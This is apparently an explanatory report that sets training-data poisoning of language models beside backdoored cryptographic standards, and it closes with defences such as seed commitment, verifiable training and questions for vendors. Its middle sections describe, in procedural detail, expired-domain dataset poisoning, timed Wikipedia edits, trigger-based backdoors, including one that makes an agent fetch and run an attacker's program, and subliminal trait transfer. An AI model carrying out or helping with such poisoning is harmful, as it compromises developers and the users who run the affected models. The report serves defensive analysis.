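A seed for an untampered generator can't reproduce the harmful orders in the 2021 experiments. Just 21 batches have about 5 × 10^19 possible orders, more than the 2 × 10^19 possible 64-bit seeds, and CIFAR-10 has over 1,500 batches of 32. Nearly all the orders a seed can produce are thoroughly mixed, so an attacker has practically no chance of finding one that runs from easy examples to hard ones. An attacker also has practically no chance of finding a seed that produces the backdoor Goldwasser and colleagues hid in a network's random numbers, because that backdoor needs a very unusual pattern.

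The best public evidence on language models comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. The seed determined both the initial weights and the data order. Models of the same size usually had similar accuracy. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and both had sudden jumps in error during training.

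Individual answers varied much more. Agreement between models from different seeds was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions with four equally popular answers, two such models would give the same answer about five times in eight. The seed therefore affects many of a model's answers, but an attacker has no known way to tell which ones without training the model.

That makes searching expensive. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the model family that van der Wal and colleagues extended, estimated that training the family with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million, or $400,000 per seed. At that price, searching for a one-in-a-million property, which a dishonest designer could do cheaply with elliptic curves, would cost about $400 billion.

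Searching for a useful seed is more realistic if the seed affects only a short final stage of training. Ganesh and colleagues took the data order from the fairest epoch of an ordinary run and briefly trained other finished models on it. Those models moved towards the same level of fairness, and the order from the least fair epoch had the opposite effect. An attacker could therefore find a useful seed for a small network by trial and error. Nobody has published a comparable result for a large language model, and the largest models in *PolyPythias* are tiny by current standards, so larger ones might behave differently. But an attacker who can set the seed for a large model's training may also be able to change its training data, which gives far more control over what the model learns.

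## Can a training data pipeline be a control point?

A training data pipeline can be a control point, because developers train language models on public sources that strangers can add to. In experiments, researchers have planted a simple backdoor with as few as 250 documents. But the attacker has less certainty than the designer of Dual EC did, because an outsider can't be sure which pages a developer will keep or what the model will learn from them. None of the studies below found a backdoor planted this way in a widely used model.

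### From web page to finished model

The data for a language model typically go through these stages:

1. A program crawls the web and copies billions of pages. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of such copies.
2. Filters remove duplicates, spam and text that they rate as poor or harmful.
3. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in whatever remains.
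4. People write good answers to sample questions, or label which of two answers is better.
5. An existing model, the teacher, writes more examples. Developers call these synthetic data.
6. In fine-tuning, the new model trains further on the labelled and synthetic examples. Developers call everything after pretraining post-training.

Anyone with a website can try to influence the crawl. Influencing the later stages usually requires access to a supplier, such as a contractor who writes sample answers.

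### Unofficial standards

A developer can assemble most of this pipeline from other people's parts. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did so for an experiment in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, described below. They pretrained their models on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text, and took their first fine-tuning examples from six public datasets, including HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements about pairs of answers. For a later stage, they followed an earlier study in using a version of HH-RLHF filtered with Llama Guard, Meta's model for recognising unsafe text.

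Shared filters and teacher models work much like defaults, although no committee approved them. Whoever wrote FineWeb's filters decided which web pages a model trained on the dataset could learn from, and a developer who downloads the finished dataset doesn't see the pages the filters removed. Companies rarely publish their full training recipes, so it is hard to tell how many products share a filter or a teacher model.

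The evidence on shared sources is better. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, and all of the training text for its multilingual version. Two smaller image collections come almost entirely from LAION-2B-en, a list of 2.3 billion captioned images. One program, img2dataset, made about three quarters of the image requests that the team observed.

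The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, may already be trying to exploit a shared source of training data. It has published millions of pieces of Russian propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) concludes that the network almost certainly aims to influence language models, and reports finding its articles in Common Crawl. Their presence there doesn't show how much any model's answers changed. Anyone can also read the articles, so publishing them is closer to lobbying a standards committee than to planting a secret constant.

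### Expired websites and timed edits

Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could cheaply alter a popular dataset. Large image collections usually contain only web addresses and captions, because distributing the images would be expensive and could break copyright or privacy rules. Each developer downloads the images separately, perhaps years later, when some of the domain names have expired. Anyone who buys an expired domain can put any picture at the old address.

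In 2023, domains costing $60 a year would have given an attacker control of at least 0.01% of the image datasets LAION-400M or COYO-700M (about 41,000 images for LAION-400M). The attack needs far fewer images. Researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time.

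Wikipedia required a different method, because its editors often undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on complete copies of the site, which Wikipedia made twice a month. The copying software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. An edit made just before that moment would stay in the copy even after an editor removed it from the live site.

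Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. For other languages, the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%. The team made no edits to test this, and Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably have reduced the numbers. They also looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison two of the image collections, and found none.

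The maintainers of six image datasets responded by publishing a hash of each image, so that developers can tell whether a file has changed. The researchers added an option to img2dataset to check these hashes. The check stops the attack but also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A developer who checked the hashes would lose more than half of the available images, which is a strong reason to leave the option off. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

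For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day so that editors could correct it. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't record whether they changed the procedure.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as the model gets larger. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data.

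Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

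The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens.

| Model size | Training data | Share that was poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained a model with 8 billion weights to answer harmful requests only if a trigger appeared. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

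Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour and a poor means of control, because the user notices at once. The largest model was small compared with today's leading ones, and the team didn't test whether the pretraining backdoor would survive post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

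Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a page into the training data, rather than producing enough documents, because someone who could guarantee one page's inclusion could make that page longer. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined this step in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They identified a route that needs neither an expired domain nor a Wikipedia account: posting in the public discussion areas of other people's websites. They also developed a method for estimating how much of this text survives crawling and filtering, and concluded that the attack is feasible.

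### A backdoor that runs commands

A more dangerous backdoor seems to need far more documents. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) had already found that three of four attacks survived post-training when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, and that the gibberish attack needed only 0.001%. Hu and colleagues then tried to plant a backdoor in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website.

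The experiments used two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a target company's computers. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software update, and described the link between the trigger and the command. These documents worked much better than planted sample conversations in which a model obeyed the trigger.

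After clean post-training, the team gave each agent about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger and ran each prompt 32 times. The table shows the share of prompts for which the command appeared in at least one of the 32 attempts. The 500,000-document figure follows from the paper's poisoning rates.

| Weights | Poisoned documents | Trigger | Prompts that produced the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | About 500,000 | File path | 92.7% |
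| 4 billion | About 500,000 | Rare string | 10.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 50,000 | Rare string | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 50,000 | Rare string | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 2,500 | Rare string | 1.4% |
| 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | 250 | Either (five runs) | 0% |

The file path worked in 50.9% of single attempts on the largest model. At the highest dose, larger models were more vulnerable, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

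The zeros in the last row don't refute the 250-document study. The behaviour was more complicated, the team measured it after post-training, and each document had only about 200 tokens, an eighth of the length that Souly and colleagues used. The row with 2,500 documents, which contain about 500,000 tokens, is a fairer comparison. In that run, the model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, or about one attempt in 1,400. Each setting with 50,000 documents or fewer was also run only once, and the results vary too much to show whether the number of documents matters more than their share of the training data.

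Half a million documents is a lot for one person to publish, but the Pravda network has published more. Souly and colleagues also cite an estimate that altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. That is more than the 0.1% Hu and colleagues used, although nobody has shown that Wikipedia edits could plant this backdoor.

Documents that read like normal technical notes would be hard to filter out. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) went further and taught a model a secret response that appeared nowhere in its training data. They present this partly as a way for a dataset's owner to prove that someone trained on it.

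### Subliminal learning

A teacher model can also pass on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals. For wolves, it worked like this:

1. They told a teacher model that it loved wolves, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
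2. They threw out every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a student, which was another copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about wolves.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

Before this training, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. Afterwards, 50.4% did when the team trained and tested the student with its default opening instruction, which identifies it as Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. With an instruction that identified it as ChatGPT instead, 97.9% did.

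A content filter misses the trait because it looks for suspicious words or ideas, and these data contain only numbers. The information is in which numbers the teacher produced slightly more often than usual. One proposed explanation is that making one word more likely in a model also affects unrelated ones. Suppose that whatever makes "wolf" more likely in a certain model also makes "782" a little more likely. A teacher that favours "wolf" then writes 782 too often. When the student learns to do the same, its weights change in a way that also favours "wolf".

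In a model with different starting weights, the number 782 might be linked to something else. That would explain why Cloud and colleagues found that numbers carried the trait only when teacher and student shared a starting model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which the instruction given to the teacher shifts the teacher's internal values in a fixed direction and the student learns to reproduce that shift. Such a shift couldn't directly induce a preference for raccoons or frogs, and those preferences didn't pass to students either.

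Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, and not when they trained all the weights. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a typical LoRA setting trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The effect also depended on the student seeing the same opening instruction in training and in testing. For students trained with the Qwen instruction, leaving it out of the test reduced the 50.4% figure to 12.9%.

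Other experiments contradict part of this. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that traits passed to students even when all the weights were trained, provided the researchers altered the teacher's internal values directly. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect without LoRA in a small model, and between models that differed in starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) concludes that the effect is strongest when teacher and student share a starting model, with decent evidence of transfer between different ones. It also reports stronger transfer with LoRA than with full training.

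*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned skills and backdoors, not just harmless preferences, can pass from teacher to student. In one test, a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found that after a student learned a preference for an animal from numbers, the preference also affected the pictures made by an image generator that used the student to read its prompts.

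Ordinary text can carry a trait too. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes datasets that passed on an attitude, such as admiration for Stalin, to different kinds of model. The attack survived filtering by another model that had been given an exact description of the attack and its subject. Some of the text contained hints, such as frequent use of "forging ahead". The post argues that these don't explain the effect, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites later work that attributes the effect to such traces and finds that human readers can often spot them. Number sequences are therefore the clearer case of a trait that no reader could find.

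An attacker could exploit this by altering a copy of a popular open model and using it to write a helpful dataset. Developers who fine-tuned the same open model on that dataset would be the most likely to inherit the trait. Nobody has shown this working outside a laboratory, and the disputes about LoRA and opening instructions suggest that it wouldn't work reliably.

### Comparison with a compromised standard

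| Method | Who needs access | Which products inherit the change | Who can use it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual EC | Someone with influence over a standards committee | Every product that uses the published points | Only someone who knows the secret number |
| Poisoned web pages | Anyone who can publish online | Models whose developers collect the pages and don't filter them out | Usually anyone who learns the trigger |
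| Altered dataset or filter | Its maintainers, or someone who breaks into their systems | Models trained on that version | Usually anyone who learns the trigger |
| Altered teacher model | Whoever trains or instructs the teacher | Its students, especially those with the same starting model | Nobody in particular if it passes on a preference, or anyone with the trigger if it passes on a backdoor |

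Poisoning web pages takes much less access than changing a standard, but the result is less predictable. Every product that used NIST's points had the same weakness. By contrast, when Hu and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-weight model three times on data with the same share of poison, the file-path trigger worked on 24% to 84% of prompts. Even the random seed, which an outside attacker can't choose, could therefore make a large difference.

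A planted trigger is also harder to keep secret than the number behind Dual EC. The poisoned documents have to be public for a crawler to find them, so anyone else who finds them can usually read the trigger. The command in Hu and colleagues' experiment partly avoids this problem, because a stranger who sets off the backdoor only makes the agent run the attacker's program, which the attacker can replace at any time without changing the model.

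However, that control belongs to whoever owns the domain name. If the attacker let it expire, somebody else could buy it and take over every agent that still had the backdoor. The new owner wouldn't need to break into a company and change a constant, as the intruder at Juniper did.

Once people discover a compromised standard, vendors can switch to another algorithm, as NIST told users of Dual EC to do. Deleting poisoned pages from a dataset, however, doesn't remove their effects from models already trained on them. The developer would have to retrain each model from a point before the poisoned data entered its training, or rely on further training that may only weaken the backdoor.

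## How can a buyer, auditor or standards body reduce the risk?

Buyers, auditors and standards bodies can reduce the risk by leaving designers fewer free choices, making changes visible, avoiding reliance on one component, and preparing to replace a component quickly. Each defence would have stopped only some of the failures in this history. Auditors can also check how a developer trained an AI model, but so far only for fairly small models or at great expense.

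### Removing discretion

A designer who can choose a constant freely can choose a harmful one. One remedy is to let each user generate the constants, but this helps only if nobody keeps a secret that can be used to exploit them. Juniper used its own constant, Q, in the Dual EC random number generator but never showed that nobody had kept such a secret.

Another remedy is to derive the constants from a seed by a public procedure. Publishing the seed afterwards proves little, because whoever chose it could have tried many seeds and kept one that gave the constants they wanted. Several standards recommended curves whose constants were hashes of a public seed, and many called them "verifiably random", although outsiders could verify only the hash. The BADA55 Research Team demonstrates the problem on its website. Using 41 graphics cards for two days, the team generated about 2^50 such curves and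 picked three whose constants begin with BADA55EC, which happens by chance about once in four billion curves.

A committee can rule out this kind of search by committing to its seed before anyone can know the result. It needs a public source of random numbers, called a randomness beacon. NIST runs a prototype that publishes 512 random bits every minute, with a time stamp, a signature and a hash of the previous output, so that later changes would show. The committee proceeds as follows:

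1. It publishes the complete procedure for turning a seed into constants, including every test that the constants must pass.
2. It picks a long random string, publishes only the string's hash, and names a future beacon output, such as next Tuesday's at noon.
3. After the beacon publishes that output, the committee reveals its string. Anyone can hash the string and compare the result with the hash from step 2.
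4. Everyone hashes the string and the beacon output together to get the seed, then runs the procedure.

For example, suppose the seed is the last two digits of the sum of two numbers. The committee commits to 58 by publishing its hash, and the beacon then publishes 71, so the seed is 29. If the committee had wanted 07, the beacon would have had to publish 49, a 1 in 100 chance. A dishonest beacon operator who wanted 07 would have needed to know the 58, but had seen only its hash. The real string has to be long, because anyone could hash all the two-digit numbers and find the one that matches.

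The procedure proves that nobody chose the seed, as long as either the committee or the beacon operator was honest. A committee that disliked the result could refuse to reveal its string and start again, but finding a one-in-a-million weakness that way would take about a million public restarts.

People who distrust NIST's constants may also distrust its beacon, so a committee should combine beacons from several operators. NIST designed its beacon format to support this. Each output includes a hash of the random value that will go into the next one, so an operator can't choose its value after seeing everyone else's.

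The seed commitment doesn't prove that the procedure is sound. If the procedure for Dual EC computed Q by multiplying P by the seed, the seed would be the secret behind Q, and everyone would know that secret.

Somebody also has to check the result. The BADA55 Research Team found that none of the Brainpool curves below 512 bits came from the procedure printed in the Brainpool standard. Apparently nobody had tried to reproduce the curves, although the standard described them as reproducible.

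A seed commitment would have prevented the Dual EC backdoor, because the NSA could not then have known the secret behind Q. It would not have helped with TEA1, whose designers built the weakness into the algorithm itself.

AI developers can use the same method to commit to a training seed, but not to a seed for privacy noise, which has to stay secret.

### Exposing changes

Programmers write source code, and a build system turns it into the file that customers run. Two builds of the same source often differ slightly, for instance because the build system adds the date. An outsider who rebuilds a program and gets a different file therefore can't tell whether someone tampered with the vendor's file. A reproducible build removes these harmless differences, so the same source and tools always produce the same file. Several people can then build the program on separate computers and compare hashes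 of the results.

At Juniper, a separate build would have exposed the intruder's change only if the engineers' own copy of the code still contained the old Q. It may have, since Bloomberg reported that hackers altered the code on a server where Juniper prepared its releases. But Checkoway and colleagues think the intruder could change the main source repository, in which case every rebuild would have contained the new Q. In either case, someone without access to those systems could have caught the change more simply by keeping a list of the product's constants and comparing it with each release.

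A digital signature shows who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but not what the issuer put in it. Juniper issued the releases with the intruder's Q, so its signature on them would have been valid. Signatures also help only customers who check them. Checkoway and colleagues could install their modified ScreenOS without a valid signature because their firewall had no certificate for checking one.

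A company that publishes an AI model should sign the settings, chat template and program code as well as the weights. Otherwise someone could add a hidden instruction to the template, and the signature on the weights would still be valid. The company should also record the exact versions of the datasets, filters, teacher models and software used in training. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, the company can then find out which of its models learned from it.

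None of this would have kept Dual EC out of RSA Security's BSAFE library. RSA itself made Dual EC the default, so an untampered copy with a valid signature would still have contained it. A training record has the same limitation, because the developer writes it and can leave things out.

### Checking how a model was trained

An auditor could check a training record by repeating the training and comparing the weights, but different chips can get different answers to the same sum. Computers round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions matters. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format common in machine learning. Adding 65,504 and −65,504, and then 1, gives 1. But adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the computer rounds to −65,504 because the format has no closer number. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

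Even chips from one manufacturer do these sums differently. NVIDIA's Ampere chips add 16 products in two groups of eight, while its later Hopper chips add all 16 at once and keep an extra bit of precision. Small differences accumulate over a long training run. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) used the same software and seed on three types of NVIDIA chip and got models with different weights.

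To solve this, the trainer and the auditor both calculated with extra precision and rounded the results after each layer of the network. Results from two chips occasionally fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer kept a log of rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. The auditor got exactly the same weights as the trainer for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long with these steps for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor, who also has to repeat the whole run.

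If the trainer and auditor get different results, they can find where the disagreement began by comparing the hashes they both keep of intermediate checkpoints. They compare the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With a million checkpoints, this takes about 20 comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the short stretch of training in dispute. The method works as long as the client can find one honest auditor and the trainer is willing to share the data and weights with that auditor.

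*Verde* (2025) describes a similar scheme in which several providers run the same job and a referee settles disputes. Its software makes every chip add numbers in the same order, which slowed a Llama model with 1 billion weights by about 60%. Running a job with two providers would therefore take about 3.2 times the computing of one ordinary run.

Badash and colleagues avoid slowing the trainer down at all. They worked out how three NVIDIA chip designs add and round, then reproduced the calculations on an ordinary processor. The results matched exactly in all 100,000 of their small test multiplications. They haven't yet applied the method to a whole model or to other manufacturers' chips.

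Spot checks take less computation than repeating the whole training run. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that keeps a signed record of every training step and replays a random sample of them. The system lengthened training by at most 19% for a model with 2 billion weights. If the developer discloses the data, outsiders can also check whether a particular document was used.

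The strength of a spot check depends on how often the trainer cheats. If the system replays 1% of the steps, a trainer who cheats in 500 steps has about a 0.7% chance (0.99^500) of avoiding every replay, but one who cheats in a single step has a 99% chance. The practical version also relies on a program that runs on the trainer's own computer, obfuscated so that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. Liu and Sharma assume that this protection holds, which is a strong assumption because the trainer can study the program for as long as they like.

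A zero-knowledge proof doesn't need that assumption. It lets a trainer prove mathematically that they followed the declared steps, without revealing the weights or data. Anyone can check the proof within seconds, but producing it is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, so proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, but the figures are hard to compare because, according to Xia and colleagues, it doesn't report the model size.

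Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model, so *zkLLMPoT* proves only how well a finished checkpoint performs on a test. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test, so the developer can't tailor the model to it. Proving the main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. But a test can reveal a backdoor only if it includes the trigger.

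Even perfect proof of the training steps would leave two gaps. If the declared dataset contains poisoned web pages, an auditor who repeats the training will get the same poisoned model. Against this, a buyer still depends on filtering the data and on backdoor scanners, which find only some kinds of trigger. The auditor would also reproduce the random-number backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues designed, because they would copy the trainer's random numbers. A seed commitment would close this second gap by preventing the trainer from choosing those numbers.

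### Avoiding dependence on one component

A system can combine two components so that an attacker has to compromise both. Hybrid key exchange does this with two encryption methods. If each component has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

That sum is correct only if the two failures are independent. They aren't if both components come from the same supplier and a break-in there compromises both at once. In the table, each component's total risk stays at 5%, but the share that comes from the supplier increases with each row.

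| Chance that the supplier is compromised | Chance that both components fail |
|---|---|
| No shared supplier | 0.25% |
| 1% | 1.16% |
| 4% | 4.01% |
| 5% | 5% |

The third figure includes the 4% chance that the supplier is compromised. In the other 96% of cases, each component has its own remaining risk of about 1.04%, so both fail about 0.01% of the time. The total is 4.01%, so the second component reduces the risk by only about a fifth.

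Components inside a product can also depend on each other. In Juniper's firewalls, a shared counter kept the second generator from running. Checkoway and colleagues recommend writing cryptographic code so that a reader can understand each function on its own. They also suggest testing whether every safeguard runs.

Another suggestion is to use one generator for values that a product sends openly and another for its secret keys. With independent seeds, this would have stopped the Dual EC attacks on TLS and VPN connections even if both generators had been Dual EC, because the public values would have revealed only the first generator's state.

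A password can also act as a second component. In the older version of IKE, a strong shared password could be used to help derive the encryption keys, which protected a VPN connection even if an attacker could predict the firewall's random numbers. The newer version, IKEv2, uses the password differently and does not provide this protection.

Adding end-to-end encryption did not fully protect TETRA radio users, because export rules had apparently weakened one version of that encryption as well as TEA1, one of TETRA's own ciphers. Two AI models from different companies may also be less independent than they seem if both learned from the same dataset or teacher model.

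### Replacing a component quickly

Some weaknesses will get past all these defences, so buyers should prepare in advance to replace components. They need a list of which products contain each component, a tested alternative, and a contract that obliges the vendor to deliver updates promptly. For an AI model, the alternative might be an earlier checkpoint or another supplier's model. Standards bodies can help by approving more than one algorithm and by speeding up certification when a vendor removes a dangerous one.

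The vendor also has to remove the old component, because an attacker may be able to switch it back on. Removing GEA-1 promptly would have stopped attackers from using it on newer phones to break sessions encrypted with stronger ciphers.

Fast replacement would not have protected Juniper's customers between 2012 and 2015, because nobody had noticed the intruder's Q. It also cannot protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. The replacement must also be better than the original, but Juniper's first repair restored its old Q, whose origin the company had never explained.

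### Questions to ask

A buyer or auditor can put the following questions to a standards committee:

| Question | Failure behind it |
|---|---|
| Who designed this algorithm, and who employs them? | The workshop papers on Dual EC did not name the NSA as its designer. |
| Has anyone outside the committee recalculated every constant? | Nobody could do this for Dual EC's Q, and apparently nobody tried for the Brainpool curves. |
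| Can a product use its own constants and still be certified? | NIST offered a way to generate new points but certified only the printed ones. |
| How many keys would an attacker really have to try? | TEA1 had an 80-bit key but only 32 bits of strength. |
| Where are the written answers to technical objections? | NIST left Dual EC's bias uncorrected after cryptographers had reported it. |

These questions are for vendors:

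| Question | Failure behind it |
|---|---|
| Who asked for this default, and did anyone pay for it? | The NSA reportedly paid RSA to make Dual EC the default in BSAFE. |
| What test shows that every safeguard runs? | The second generator in Juniper's firewalls never ran, and the certification laboratory missed this. |
| Who compares the constants in each release with an independent record? | Juniper shipped an intruder's Q for more than three years. |
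| Can anyone use the product before the owner sets a password or token? | Attackers ran their own code on exposed Ray clusters. |
| Can the model file run code when it loads, and does the signature cover the template? | Attackers have hidden malicious code in pickle files. |
| Where does the seed for privacy noise come from? | Prabhu and colleagues found software that took it from the server's clock. |
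| Which datasets and teacher models did you use, and can you prove which versions? | Anyone could buy an expired domain and replace images in a popular dataset. |
| How soon can you replace a broken component, and will you remove the old one? | Phones still supported GEA-1 years after ETSI had banned it. |
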